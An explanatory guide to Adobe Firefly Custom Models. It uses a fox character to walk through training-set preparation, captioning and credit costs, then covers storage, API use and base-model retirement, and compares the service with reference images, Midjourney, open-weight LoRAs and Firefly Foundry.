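**The Concept ID**, which only subject models have, must be in every caption because the model learns what the name means from the pictures captioned with it. When the same name appears with 20 different scenes, the fox is the main thing the scenes have in common, so training connects the name to the fox. A caption with only "a fox" changes what the model draws for the ordinary word and adds little to the meaning of the name. Adobe tells users to put the Concept ID in their prompts too, because otherwise nothing in the prompt refers to the trained character.

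The name should be unusual, like DreamBooth's rare identifiers. In its 2024 guidance, Adobe asked for a proper noun of at least three characters and suggested "Spot" for a dog called Spot, which is not ideal because "spot" can also mean a mark or a place. It also recommended making the concept "gray cat" instead of "cat" if the cat should always be grey, but permanent traits like this now go into the tags.

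### A good set and a bad one

The illustrator calls the fox Ruskit, a word that probably means nothing to the base model. Here are two sets of drawings that would both meet the technical requirements:

| | Good set | Bad set |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Ink and watercolour in all 20 | Ink and watercolour in 15, pencil in 5 |
| Views | Front, side and back, some close up | Front view in 18 |
| Clothes | Raincoat in 8, other clothes or none in 12 | Raincoat in all 20 |
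| Props | Different from drawing to drawing | A red lantern in 16 |
| Background | Simple, with many different places | Plain white in all 20 |
| Other characters | None | A badger in 6 |

The drawings in the good set share little besides the fox and the technique, while those in the bad set also share the coat, the white background and, mostly, the lantern. If the illustrator asked for Ruskit swimming in a lake after training on the bad set, the fox might well appear in a raincoat, facing forward and holding a lantern, with little of the lake visible. Ruskit could also take on some of the badger's features, because six of the pictures captioned with Ruskit's name would show both animals.

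Firefly might caption one of the good drawings "A fox in a coat on a bike". The illustrator would add the name and the details:

- "Ruskit rides a red bicycle along a harbour wall in the rain, wearing a yellow raincoat."

Captions for two other drawings could be:

- "Seen from above, Ruskit rolls out dough on a kitchen table."
- "A close-up of Ruskit asleep in an armchair under a blue blanket."

All three captions contain the Concept ID, but they begin differently and share no other phrase. They name the raincoat, the bicycle and the blanket so the model can treat these as separate from the fox.

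Suitable tags would be "orange fox", "long narrow muzzle", "white-tipped tail", "uneven ink line" and "watercolour texture". "Yellow raincoat" is not among them, because the illustrator sometimes wants to draw Ruskit without it.

Once the model is ready, a prompt could be "Ruskit reads a newspaper on a train, wearing a yellow raincoat, seen from the side". This prompt reuses wording from the captions, as Adobe recommends, and describes the same general kind of scene as the training drawings. Adobe says a model preserves the trained identity less well when the prompt asks for something unrelated, such as a black-and-white illustration of a rocket from a model trained on colourful lifestyle photographs.

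### What the training set score measures

Before training, Firefly rates the whole set from 1 to 100 and suggests improvements, such as removing a picture whose style doesn't match the others. Adobe's product page still lists a target score of 85 or more, but the October instructions no longer mention a score and refer only to a "Model analysis" panel with recommendations.

Adobe now describes the score more cautiously. In the January 2026 version of *How to train Firefly Custom Models*, it defined the score as the likelihood that the model would generate high-quality results. By August it described the score as an evaluation of the training set against its best practices, and added only that high-quality sets "correlate with high-quality results". The later description is more plausible because Firefly calculates the score before the custom model exists, so the score cannot be based on the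 model's pictures.

The score also doesn't measure whether the images match what the user wants. The pencil sketches in the bad set may well lower it, but the software can't determine whether the red lantern is an accident or an essential part of the character. Twenty excellent drawings of the wrong version of the fox could score very highly. Adobe has not published how it calculates the score, or how often models that score above 85 turn out better than those below it. The score is useful for finding mistakes, but the user has to generate some pictures to find out whether the model works.

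If the illustrator edits captions or tags in response to the suggestions, Firefly has to analyse the set again before training can begin.

### Starting the training

When the illustrator selects "Train", they have to give permission for Firefly to train on the images. They must confirm that they have the necessary rights to the images, accept that Adobe may analyse images of people to create the model, and promise that using the model won't infringe anyone's copyright, likeness or privacy. This is a legal statement about every picture in the set. Adobe suggests that enterprises without enough pictures of their own can license some from Adobe Stock for training.

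Training takes from 30 minutes to several hours. Adobe says the time depends on the complexity of the training set and, in its March instructions, also on the number of models in training at the time. Part of the wait may therefore be a queue, which would help explain why it is so much longer than the few minutes researchers have reported for small fine-tuning methods. The user can close the browser tab during training, and Adobe emails them when the model is ready.

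### What it costs

Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, updated on 27 November 2026, lists 500 credits for training a custom model and 20 credits per generation, but doesn't give the number of images in a generation. According to the March instructions, each generation produced two images. The product page lists "20 credits per image generation", which could mean 20 credits for each image or 20 each time the user selects "Generate".

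The second reading is more likely. MD Bilal347996596kvo (2025), in *Question About Firefly Image Generation Credits*, asked on Adobe's forum whether four images from one prompt cost 20 credits or 80. The accepted answer was that Firefly counts the four images as one generation and charges the rate once. That exchange concerned the ordinary Firefly Image 4 model, but Adobe also charges by the generation for custom models. The FAQ also specifies one image per generation for Firefly Image 4 Ultra and has no such note for custom models.

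At launch, 20 credits bought two images, and the price is probably still 10 credits per image. The October instructions for generating pictures don't include the number of images, so Adobe may have changed it. Users can check by comparing their credit balance before and after one generation.

At two images per generation, 100 images cost:

- **Training:** 500 credits
- **Generation:** 100 ÷ 2 × 20 = 1,000 credits
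- **Total:** 1,500 credits, or 15 per image

If each generation returned only one image, the total would be 2,500 credits. Because of the training fee, small projects cost more per image. Ten images would cost 600 credits, or 60 each, while 500 images would average 11 credits each.

Creative Cloud Pro, Adobe's subscription to its full set of creative applications, includes 4,000 credits a month. The 100 images would use 37.5% of them. Other individual plans have much less room:

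| Plan | Credits per month | Left after training one model | Images from the remaining credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Cloud Pro | 4,000 | 3,500 | 350 |
| Photography 1TB | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Photoshop only, subscribed before 17 June 2025 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Lightroom | 250 | Not enough to train | None |
| Photoshop only, subscribed since then | 25 | Not enough to train | None |

The last column assumes two images per generation. Unused credits expire each month, so a Lightroom subscriber can't save up two months' credits to train a model. But credits from several subscriptions add up, so a Photoshop subscriber who also takes out Firefly Standard, with its 2,000 credits, would have enough for the model and the 100 images.

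Adobe also advertises unlimited "standard" generations with Creative Cloud Pro, but these don't include custom models. Adobe's *Creative Cloud Generative AI features* classes the custom models beta as a premium feature, which always uses credits. Adobe currently treats custom models as a standard feature for eligible enterprise customers.

### Refunds and second attempts

Adobe deducts 500 credits as soon as training starts. Users who cancel lose the credits, but Adobe refunds them if training fails because of an internal error. If a generation fails to complete, Adobe usually returns the credits within minutes, though in rare cases it can take up to 24 hours. Adobe does not offer a refund for a model that works but draws its subject badly.

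Once training has finished, the user cannot add images, fix a caption or continue the training. The user can instead duplicate the model, which copies its images into a new draft, then make the changes and train again for another 500 credits. Users will have to do the same to move to a newer base model after Adobe retires the old one.

A second attempt is therefore worth budgeting for. If the illustrator trains on the bad set, generates ten test pictures, notices the lantern and starts again with better drawings, the first attempt will have used 600 credits. The second model and its 100 images use another 1,500, which brings the total to 2,100 credits, slightly more than Firefly Standard provides in a month.

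## Storing, using and replacing a trained model

When training finishes, the Ruskit model appears in the illustrator's list of models on the Firefly website. The illustrator can use it but can't download it. Adobe tells individuals on its product page that it hosts the model and that they use it "entirely through Adobe's platform". Enterprises can't get a copy either.

A Firefly custom model works only while Adobe keeps running the base model it depends on. By contrast, people who download a LoRA file from a library such as Civitai can keep it and run it on their own computer for as long as they like.

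### Where Adobe keeps the images and the model

Adobe has described storage in detail only for enterprises, in its March 2025 security fact sheet. Uploaded images first go through a virus scan. Adobe then encrypts them with a key the customer manages and puts them in the customer's own storage area in Amazon's cloud. After training, it stores the delta weights (the changes to the base model) there too. It also keeps a copy for two weeks in an encrypted cache, a temporary store that speeds up use of the model.

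Each generation then goes as follows:

1. Adobe's sign-in service confirms who the user is and whether their licence covers custom models.
2. The custom models service checks that the user has permission to use this particular model.
3. The service fetches the delta weights from the cache. If the cached copy has expired, the storage service decrypts the long-term copy with the customer's key and sends that instead.
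4. The service combines the delta weights with the base model and generates the images.
5. Firefly puts the images in a temporary store and sends the user's browser a link to them.
6. If the user downloads, saves or edits an image, Firefly attaches Content Credentials, which are signed metadata about how the image was made.

Removing a person's permission should therefore take effect the next time that person tries to generate an image. Withdrawing the encryption key may take longer to work, because Firefly needs the key only after the cached copy expires. Adobe doesn't discuss that case.

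The Content Credentials identify the tools used to make the image but never include the prompt. Digital Camera World reported that the metadata also records the custom model. Adobe keeps a copy of the credentials in its own cloud, so it can recover them if someone removes them from the file.

Adobe stores an enterprise's training images and delta weights in the customer's assigned region, which is the eastern United States, western Europe or Asia-Pacific. In 2025, however, it processed and stored images that users uploaded as style references in the United States, wherever the user was. A European company whose training images were stored in Ireland could therefore have its style references stored in Virginia.

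Much less is known about individual accounts. Adobe hosts the models, keeps them private by default and saves them in the user's projects, which are shared folders. Deleting a model also deletes the images and captions used to train it. Generation probably works much as it does for enterprises, but individuals may not get the customer-managed key or the assigned region. Adobe may also review private models, since Digital Camera World reported that the company regularly reviews users' models and removes those that break its rules.

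Adobe's *Custom Models Generate Image API Tutorial* includes a sample record of a style model from December 2024, with a listed size of 16,513,991,265 bytes, about 16.5 gigabytes. This seems inconsistent with the evidence that Adobe uses LoRA, because LoRA corrections normally take up megabytes. The record may be invented, or the size may cover more than the delta weights. Adobe may also have switched methods before Yumer mentioned LoRA in 2025. If the figure is real, it would help explain the cache, because fetching and decrypting that much data for every picture would be slow.

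### Generating a picture

A week after the launch, ReyReyM (2026) asked on Adobe's forum why the model menu didn't list their new model (*How do I use my new custom model that I created*). The accepted answer was to open Model Inventory, the list of trained models, and choose "Generate in Firefly" from the model's own menu.

In the October 2026 version of Firefly, the illustrator selects "Generate image", chooses Ruskit from the model menu and writes a prompt that includes the Concept ID, "Ruskit". A badge next to the model's name shows the version of the Firefly image model it was trained on, which will matter when Adobe retires that version.

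The illustrator can also add a reference image to guide the composition. Suppose a page of a picture book needs the fox on the left, a window on the right and space for text at the top. This layout is easier to sketch than to describe, so the illustrator can use a sketch as the reference image, describe the scene in the prompt and rely on the custom model for the fox's appearance. The reference image affects only that generation and doesn't change the model.

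According to Adobe's developer documentation, negative prompts, which list what a picture should not contain, can't be used with custom models built on Image Model 3 or 4. A user therefore can't rely on one to stop a model trained on too many lanterns from drawing them.

In April 2026, Adobe's *Generate images using Firefly Custom Models* described another aid for enterprises, a beta feature called Prompt Rewrite. It expanded a short English prompt with details based on the model's captions and tags, which is one documented use of the tags after training. If a character model had the tag "white-tipped tail", for example, the feature could add the tail to a prompt that left it out. Prompt Rewrite worked only with Image Model 4 custom models, and Adobe turned it on for subjects and photorealistic styles but not for illustration styles. Users could read the rewritten prompt, edit it or switch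 the feature off.

The illustrator can also work in Firefly Boards, the shared canvas, where custom models are in the same menu as Adobe's general models and partner models. According to Adobe's *Custom Models to generate images*, users can make variations of a picture on the canvas, expand it beyond its edges, turn it into a 3D object or use it as the first frame of a video. Some of these steps use other models. A partner model that animates Ruskit, for instance, works from the picture alone, without the custom model's training, so the fox may change when it turns round.

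### Editing an existing picture

To edit a picture, the illustrator uploads it or opens it from Adobe's cloud storage, picks a custom model and describes the change. Adobe also offers tools for marking up the picture, filling or removing an area, extending the edges, enlarging the image and removing the background. Firefly keeps each edit as a separate version, so the illustrator can go back to an earlier one.

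An illustrator whose custom model uses Image Model 4 can't edit pictures with that model, but can open a generated picture in Photoshop and use the ordinary generative tools there. Those tools work from the picture alone, so they can remove a lamp post but are less reliable for adding a second view of the fox.

### Working in other Adobe applications

Designers can also use a custom model in Photoshop, Illustrator, Express or GenStudio. In Photoshop, for example, a designer can generate a background in the trained style and then add a product photograph and text.

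Adobe doesn't break the list of applications down by plan, but individuals will probably have little use for GenStudio, its marketing application.

### Why an SVG file is a tracing

Enterprises can download a picture as a JPEG or an SVG. A JPEG is a raster image, a grid of coloured pixels. An SVG is normally a vector image, which uses points and curves to define each shape. A designer can therefore enlarge it without blurring and move or recolour each part.

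Firefly's custom models produce only pixels. To make an SVG, Adobe's software has to find the edges between areas of colour in the finished picture and fit curves to them. Adobe compares this to Illustrator's image tracing.

Tracing an image doesn't reproduce the way a designer might have built the drawing. In a vector drawing, an ink line can be a single path with an adjustable thickness. Tracing turns that line into a filled outline, so the designer can't make it thinner by changing one setting. Adobe says the export doesn't create editable strokes. It also warns that the export can produce extra points and overly complex paths, mostly from detailed images, and occasionally adds shapes that weren't in a simple image.

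Ruskit would be a poor candidate for tracing, because watercolour changes gradually from one tone to another and a tracing has to break those changes into many separate patches. A flat icon with three colours should work much better.

SVG export works only on the Firefly website and only for illustrations and icons. In April, Adobe noted that the SVG files did not carry signed credentials. Individuals can't use the export, but they can download the picture and trace it in Illustrator, with similar limitations.

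### Calling a custom model from a program

A company that needs hundreds of pictures can have its own software request them through the Firefly API. According to Adobe's *Changelog*, the API has supported custom models since 11 March 2025.

Suppose a publisher has trained an enterprise model of Ruskit. Its program first exchanges a client ID and a secret for an access token that lasts 24 hours. It then requests a list of the available models, which includes each model's base model, Concept ID and unique asset ID. The publisher has to give the program access to the model, as it would a colleague.

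The request for two pictures from a model built on Image Model 4 looks like this:

```
POST /v3/images/generate-async
x-model-version: image4_custom
x-api-key: YOUR_CLIENT_ID
Authorization: Bearer YOUR_ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "prompt": "Ruskit reads a newspaper on a train",
  "numVariations": 2,
  "customModelId": "YOUR_MODEL_ASSET_ID"
}
```

The second line is the version header, which specifies the generation of custom model to run. Before the pictures are ready, the API returns a job number and an address where the program can check progress. Adobe's sample code checks every five seconds until the job succeeds or fails.

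Developers should be careful when copying Adobe's examples. Both the tutorial and the shorter overview still use the header value "image3_custom", which is for models that Adobe planned to stop supporting in June 2026.

Custom models built on Image Model 5 are still a beta feature in the API. They use the same endpoint, or request address, as the ordinary Image Model 5, according to Adobe's *Firefly beta services*. The older examples don't cover the header for these models, so developers need the beta documentation. Adobe warns in *Migrating to the Image5 Model* that the old and new request formats are incompatible, so developers also have to rewrite their requests. Adobe's instructions for the new format are inconsistent. The migration guide lists "aspectRatio" among the removed fields, but the examples in *Using the Generate Image API with Image5* include it.

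### Sharing a model

An individual can share a model by email or with a direct link, and the recipient can be on any Adobe plan. Recipients can generate pictures with the model, but they can't edit, retrain or share it. The illustrator could let an art director try out scenes with Ruskit this way.

Projects need more care because everyone with access to a project can use every model in it, including any that the owner adds later. If the illustrator keeps the models for Ruskit and an unannounced character in the same project, a collaborator invited to use one can also use the other. Keeping the models in separate projects avoids this.

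Adobe's current help page on sharing lists three roles: editors can change and use a model, reviewers can only help review it, and generators can only make pictures with it. The product page for individuals still describes only permission to make pictures. The roles may apply mainly to enterprises, although the help page also carries the notice about the individual beta. The options in the sharing window are the best guide to what a particular account allows.

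Enterprise administrators can block sharing outside the organisation. The licence also limits enterprises to internal use. Under Adobe's terms, an advertising agency can give its clients pictures made with a custom model but must not let them use the model itself.

### When Adobe retires the base model

A custom model's delta weights fit only one base model, so the custom model stops working when Adobe withdraws that base model. Under the enterprise terms, customers must retrain an affected model to keep generating images with it.

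Adobe's *Retrain your custom models*, published on 28 April 2026, gives end dates for older custom models. Customers could generate images with models based on Image Model 3 through 10 June 2026 and can use those based on Image Model 4 through 19 April 2027. Adobe also wrote that new models would use Image Model 5 "as of April 20, 2025", unless the customer chose Image Model 4 during a preview period.

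The year 2025 must be a mistake. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which European law requires, dates the EU release of Image Model 5 to October 2025. Adobe didn't add Image Model 4 to its API until 29 April 2025, nine days after the supposed switch to Image Model 5. The year 2026 fits much better. The switch would then have come eight days before Adobe updated the page, and Image Model 4 custom models would have exactly one more year.

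By 13 May, Adobe had removed all the dates from its page *Retrain your custom models*, and a copy of the page from November doesn't have them either. Adobe may have changed its plans or may only have shortened the page. It did not announce an extension on the page, so enterprises should keep planning for April 2027 unless their account manager confirms a different date.

It is less clear whether the dates apply to individuals. The April page was written for organisations and refers to publishing models to "all users within your organization". A companion page from the same day described custom models as exclusive to enterprises. The enterprise licence terms also don't cover individual subscribers. The dates therefore give the illustrator neither a formal deadline nor a guarantee of service until April 2027.

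In practice, individuals have the same technical problem. After enterprises moved on, Adobe would have to keep Image Model 4 running just for the beta's first models, which seems unlikely for a beta. For an illustrator with a model from March 2026, the likely end date is therefore 19 April 2027, about four and a half months from now.

### Replacing a model from March 2026

To replace the model, the illustrator has to duplicate it and train the copy, as they would to correct a mistake. According to Adobe's latest page on retraining, the feature is only for enterprises, but the steps are the same and leave the old model unchanged. If duplicating doesn't work, the illustrator can upload the drawings again.

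The illustrator should replace the Ruskit model while the old one still works, so that they can compare the two:

1. **Check the base model.** The badge should confirm that the old model uses Image Model 4.
2. **Save a set of test pictures.** Ten prompts should cover different views, clothes and places, including some scenes that the book actually needs.
3. **Copy the captions, tags and Concept ID into a separate document.** Adobe's April instructions describe duplication as a "recaptioning process", so Firefly may replace captions that the illustrator corrected by hand.
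4. **Check the drawings against the current minimum size.** The illustrator should export any that are too small again from the originals, since enlarging them adds no real detail.
5. **Duplicate the model, correct the text and train the copy.** The new model should have an Image Model 5 badge.
6. **Run the same ten prompts again.** The illustrator can then compare the fox's muzzle, the ink line and how well each picture follows its prompt.

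At current prices, this costs:

- **Ten generations with the old model:** 200 credits
- **Training the new model:** 500 credits
- **Ten generations with the new model:** 200 credits
- **Total:** 900 credits

That is a little under a quarter of the monthly allowance on Creative Cloud Pro. It also just fits within the 1,000 credits of the Photography 1TB plan, but a second attempt would need another 700 credits and have to wait until the next month. If the illustrator already has good test pictures from the old model and their prompts, the first attempt uses only 700 credits.

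The new fox won't be identical even with the same drawings and captions, because Image Model 5 will fill in the details that the drawings don't determine. In a half-finished picture book, the fox's appearance could visibly change partway through. It is safer to finish the book with the old model before April and use the new one for the next project.

The replacement is a separate model, so anyone who was invited directly to the old one will probably need a new invitation. An enterprise also has to put the new asset ID into its programs. Its licence limits how many trained models it can store, so it may have to delete the old one to make room. Deleting a model also removes its training images and captions, so customers should save their own copies first.

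## How well it works, and how it compares with the alternatives

Adobe's most specific claims about custom models are about companies that use them. Subramaniam gave Creative Bloq three examples in March 2026. Amazon Fresh, Amazon's grocery business, had cut its turnaround time by 93%. Newell Brands, which owns Sharpie and Yankee Candle, was making campaign visuals five times faster. IPG Health, a network of healthcare advertising agencies, had built a brand identity in 10 days.

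All three figures measure speed. An illustrator needs to know whether Ruskit will still look like Ruskit in the fortieth picture and whether the picture will match the prompt, and the figures don't measure either.

### What the customer figures measure

According to Adobe's *KINESSO helps Amazon Fresh scale branded creative content at speed*, the advertising agency KINESSO trained a custom model on approved Amazon Fresh images for a Christmas campaign and produced 262 new ones with a "93% faster turnaround time" than before. Adobe also writes that production time fell by 93%, which would reduce six working weeks to about two days. That fits its statement that lead times went from weeks to days.

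Adobe doesn't say how long the work took before or after, or whether the later time includes training the model and sorting out bad pictures. The comparison also favors the custom model, because Amazon Fresh had based its campaigns on staged photography, and almost any image generator is faster than a photo shoot. KINESSO would have had to make the same campaign with Firefly's ordinary model to find out what the custom model contributed. The designers also used reference images to control the layout, so the custom model wasn't solely responsible for the result.

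The closest thing to evidence of likeness is a remark by Andy Duke, who directs creative and experience design at KINESSO. Duke said that Firefly could make a Santa hat out of strawberries and "have it feel totally on brand". Duke presumably knows the brand well, but was judging KINESSO's own work, and the remark appears in Adobe's marketing material.

Newell's figure reflects even more than the effect of the custom model. Adobe attributes the fivefold speed to a "reimagined workflow" for promoting slime products at Elmer's, Newell's school supplies brand. Newell had also brought in Adobe's software for managing projects, storing files and adapting designs, any of which could have saved time.

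At Elmer's, the custom models generated hundreds of backdrops, and the designers then added the product images themselves. This was sensible, because Adobe doesn't recommend custom models for reproducing packaging exactly. But it means the campaign didn't test whether a custom model could draw the product accurately.

The European team at Newell's Yankee Candle trained a model to wrap a bow around a candle. The company's tests found that advertisements with the bow did better with consumers than those without it. This result helps a marketing team choose between two designs, but it doesn't compare generated pictures with photographs or one generator with another. Newell also says, in Business Wire's *Newell Brands Embraces Adobe Firefly and Adobe Express*, that custom models accelerated content production for Paper Mate packaging by 75%, but that figure measures only speed.

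The IPG Health figure turns out not to describe a custom model at all. Elsakr (2024), in *IPG Health’s Studio Rx supercharges campaign production with Adobe Firefly*, told the story in more detail two years earlier. Studio Rx, an IPG Health production company, wanted a family of cartoon characters called the Rxies. The work went as follows:

1. Artists drew the characters by hand.
2. The team turned the sketches into finished art with Firefly's Structure Reference and Style Reference, which take the layout from one picture and the look from another.
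3. Designers retouched the results to make them consistent. The team had more than 20 finished images on its website within 10 days.
4. The team then trained a custom model on 20 of the images, to put the characters in new places and poses.

The 10 days cover the first set of images, before the custom model existed. So one of Adobe's three headline results for custom models came from reference images, the main alternative to training. The custom model may well have helped afterwards, as Elsakr, an Adobe vice president, wrote that the team could use it "without too much retouching", but he gave no figures for that stage.

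Adobe's website also says that Tapestry, the fashion company behind Coach, cut the time it takes to develop ideas from weeks to days, and that the streaming service Paramount+ delivered more than 10,000 personalised visuals. It says MRM Brazil, an advertising agency, increased sales by 16.6%. Sales at least reflect how customers responded, but they also depend on prices, the season and advertising spending, so without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the increase came from the custom model.

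These results are good evidence that large companies find custom models useful enough to put into production. They show almost nothing about likeness, and they are weak evidence of how much time an individual would save, since an illustrator working alone has no photo shoots or approval rounds to cut.

### Reviews and user reports

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled, independent test of Firefly Custom Models. Such a test would involve training several models, running the same prompts through them and the alternatives, and having people judge the results without knowing which system made each image.

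The closest thing to a hands-on review is an article in Digital Camera World, whose reporter watched Trani demonstrate a model. But Trani works for Adobe and chose the training images and prompts. Creative Bloq was enthusiastic about the idea at launch, but said the models' effectiveness and consistency "remains to be seen".

In a later, broader review, *Best AI Art Generators in 2026*, Collier (2026) compared Firefly with ChatGPT Images, Gemini and Midjourney and chose it for artwork that will become part of a professional workflow, particularly one involving Adobe's video editor, Premiere. That is a reason to use Firefly, but it is mostly a judgement about how well the tools work together.

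There are few user reports, and most are about access. Some people who replied to Goyal's launch notice said they couldn't train a model. Other replies include one that called the feature "the worst of ai" and one that praised the panda mascot, but neither described any results.

In May, hamburgtike (2026) reported a more serious problem in *Issue with Custom Model Training and Lost Trained Model*. The user had spent about 500 credits on a model that worked at first but reverted to an untrained draft within a week or so. Attempts to train another one failed with the message "Exceeded concurrency limit", which normally means that too many jobs are running at once. The only reply, a day later, was that the problem had gone to someone else at Adobe.

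This is a single case, and people are more likely to post when something goes wrong. But users can't download their models, so they can't restore one from a backup.

### How custom models tend to fail

Research on similar methods gives a better idea of what can go wrong with the pictures themselves. Malca and colleagues had ChatGPT write difficult prompts, which combined an appearance, an action, a place and a style. One example is a subject dressed as a wizard, doing a spell in a cavern, as a digital painting. They ran such prompts through six customisation methods and describe four kinds of failure:

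- The model ignored the trained subject and drew only the rest of the prompt, as with a puppet that was supposed to be a robot.
- It drew the subject but couldn't put it in a new scene or action, as with a toy that was supposed to be surfing.
- It got the prompt wrong in some other way, as with a doll that was supposed to be a sky pirate.
- It followed the prompt, but the subject no longer looked like itself, as with a puppet playing the violin.

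The researchers chose these pictures to show what their method could correct, so they don't indicate how often each failure happens. The pictures came from several versions of Stable Diffusion and from Flux, and Firefly may do better or worse. But the failures occurred in both older and newer types of network, and they are consistent with Adobe's advice to stay close to the training images when writing prompts.

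The illustrator should therefore test the Ruskit model on the hardest scenes in the book. A prompt such as "Ruskit asleep in an armchair" resembles a training caption and will probably work. "Ruskit dressed as a sea captain, steering through a storm at night" is a better test because it changes the clothes, action, place and light at once.

### Reference images in general models

The simplest alternative is to give a general model a picture of the character along with the prompt. In November 2026, Adobe listed Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6, called Sunburst and Flare, among the recent additions to Firefly.

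Google and OpenAI haven't published exactly how these models work, but the general method is well known. An encoder turns the reference image into vectors, much as a text encoder does with the words of a prompt. The image generator then uses both sets of vectors to make the new picture. The generator's weights don't change, so the user has to supply the reference again for each new picture.

According to Malca and colleagues, reference-image methods avoid training and storing a separate model for each subject, but often depend on very large-scale training, which the developer does beforehand. Some work only for one kind of subject, such as faces or pets. Some learn from pictures generated by other researchers' fine-tuned models, so part of the fine-tuning has in effect been done in advance for every user.

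The main advantage for the illustrator is that no training is needed before the first picture. They don't have to correct captions, wait up to several hours or risk 500 credits on a disappointing result. If one reference doesn't work, they can try another within a minute.

Using references with a general model may also be cheaper in the long run, depending on the price per image. A custom model costs 500 credits to train and then probably 10 per image. If a general model cost 20 credits per image, the custom model would save 10 credits on each one and become cheaper overall after 50 images. If the general model cost 10 or less, the custom model would never make up the cost of training.

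A reference image also contains a lot that the user doesn't want to keep. If Ruskit is standing by a window in the reference, the model has to infer whether to keep the window. The user can prompt for the same fox in a different place, but it is harder to explain which aspects of an ink line are essential.

Small errors can also accumulate. If the illustrator uses each generated picture as the reference for the next, the muzzle may change a little each time. Using the original drawings as the reference every time avoids most of this.

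Reference images have a clear advantage for scenes with several characters. Adobe recommends training a separate custom model for each character, and the user picks one model per generation. A general model that accepts several references can use pictures of Ruskit and the badger together, though it may still mix them up.

Adobe also has ways to keep a character consistent without a custom model. May (2026), in *Adobe solves one of AI's most maddening problems*, reported on a Firefly update for character consistency on 18 June. The article's screenshot shows Carla, a brown-haired girl in a pink dress, whom Firefly Image 5 generated in a 3D animation style from a detailed text prompt. A character invented inside Firefly is an easier case than Ruskit, who already exists in years of drawings, because the user can accept small differences from what they had imagined, such as a change to Carla's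 nose.

In November, Adobe added a similar option to its assistant. Users can set up characters, products and colours once, and the assistant applies them in every project. Adobe hasn't published likeness scores for either feature, so the headline's claim that it has solved the problem is premature.

### Midjourney's style and character references

Midjourney, a subscription image generator, introduced style and character references in early 2024, before Adobe offered custom models to individuals. The website AI Productivity also said of the March 2026 launch that Adobe was "not first here".

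A style reference carries over a picture's colours, medium, texture and lighting, but is meant to leave out its subject. The user can set its strength and combine several pictures. Midjourney also has moodboards, collections of images that influence the look of everything the user generates with them. That makes a moodboard the closest equivalent to a style model, although the user doesn't write captions for the images or decide which traits stay fixed.

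Midjourney warned in 2024 that its character reference feature would not copy exact details such as freckles or the logo on a T-shirt. Its 2025 model, version 7, replaced the feature with Omni Reference, which also works for objects. Omni Reference accepted only one picture and used twice as much of the subscriber's computing allowance as an ordinary image. The one-picture limit is serious for a character like Ruskit, because a front view doesn't show the white tip of the tail.

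Midjourney is a good choice for someone still looking for a style, since trying out a reference takes only a moment. AI Productivity argues that, for a designer who already works in Photoshop or Illustrator, Adobe's real advantage is that custom models are part of the same set of applications. This advantage is one of convenience, which matters more when the designer is making hundreds of pictures.

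### Training a LoRA on an open-weight model

Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion or some versions of Flux. Users can train a LoRA for such a model, which probably works much as Adobe's custom models do. According to AI Productivity, Stable Diffusion users have been training LoRAs since 2023.

The user keeps the resulting file, so no company can retire it. The user also controls the settings that Firefly hides. If the fox's pose hardly changes from picture to picture, a lower rank or a shorter training run may help. Most training programs can save several versions during a run, so the user can compare them and pick the one that best balances likeness to the fox with how closely the pictures match the prompt.

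Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card pays only for electricity when making another training attempt, and people without one can rent a card online. Training can take only a few minutes, though larger and newer models need more time and memory. In Firefly, five attempts would cost the illustrator 2,500 credits before they generated any pictures.

In return, the user has to install the software, choose the settings and work out what went wrong when the pictures are bad. Some open-weight base models also have licences that restrict commercial use. Firefly writes captions and flags unsuitable images, but many LoRA users have to set this up themselves.

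Whether an open-weight LoRA produces better-looking images than a Firefly custom model depends on the training and the base model. The open-weight option suits people who enjoy experimenting or need to be sure that the model will still work in five years. For an illustrator who only wants to finish a picture book, the time spent on settings may be worth more than the Firefly credits would cost.

### Firefly Foundry and the Disney agreement

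Adobe trains Firefly Foundry models on a company's full catalogue, and they can generate images, video, audio, vector graphics and 3D objects. A custom model generates only images.

Adobe's specialists, including machine learning scientists and engineers, work with the customer to decide what the model should do. They check the training material, train the model, review its output with the customer's creative teams and adjust the model again before it goes into production. They can add new campaigns or designs later, whereas individuals can't do any of these steps with a custom model.

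Adobe sells Foundry to "select enterprise customers" and describes the service without giving a price. Given the staff involved, it must cost far more than 500 credits. A company also needs the rights to a large catalogue, so Foundry isn't a realistic alternative for an individual or a small studio.

Disney is the best-known customer. On 16 June 2026, Adobe (2026) announced that it was working with the research and development division of Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks. Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026) reported that the models used characters from Frozen, Moana, Lilo & Stitch and Cars. One model generates concepts for rides and attractions, another turns rough sketches into finished 2D concept art, and a separate tool turns concepts into 3D prototypes.

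On 9 November, Adobe (2026) and Disney expanded this into a multi-year agreement. Adobe became an "Official AI Innovation Partner", and Disney gets early access to new Adobe technology along with dedicated engineers and researchers. StudioLAB, which tests new technology for Disney's film studios, also joined, as did ESPN Edge, which does the same for its sports broadcaster. According to an Adobe (2026) blog post from the same day, the first StudioLAB projects will be custom models for post-production and visual effects. ESPN will look at highlights, documentaries and its archive.

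Adobe describes the output of these models as "production-ready", but the uses Disney has disclosed so far are mostly more modest. In the press release, Imagineering is "already using" Foundry, while in the blog post its designers are "experimenting" with it. Concept art for a ride only has to be good enough for colleagues to judge the idea, and visitors never see it. Creative Bloq's *Disney's AI deal with Adobe is raising eyebrows* also noted that the agreement focuses on Disney's internal work rather than on finished content. Visual effects would be a much harder test, because a character has to look right in every frame on a cinema screen.

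Creative Bloq also reported that Disney's earlier deal with OpenAI collapsed when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, and that some of Disney's internal AI projects had attracted ridicule. A supplier that builds private models from Disney's own material was therefore attractive for reasons that have little to do with picture quality.

The two companies also have commercial reasons to praise each other. The agreement lets Adobe promote its work with Disney at events and in marketing campaigns, and Adobe will increase its presence on Disney's media platforms. Neither company has published results, such as the share of generated images that Disney's artists accept. The agreement is good evidence that a company with very valuable characters will allow a generator to be trained on them under the company's control. We have to wait for the film projects to see whether Foundry draws those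 characters more accurately than a cheaper method would.

### Do better general models make training unnecessary?

General models have improved quickly, and many people now get a consistent character from a few reference images. If they keep improving, the illustrator might reasonably doubt that it's worth preparing 20 drawings, correcting their captions and paying for training.

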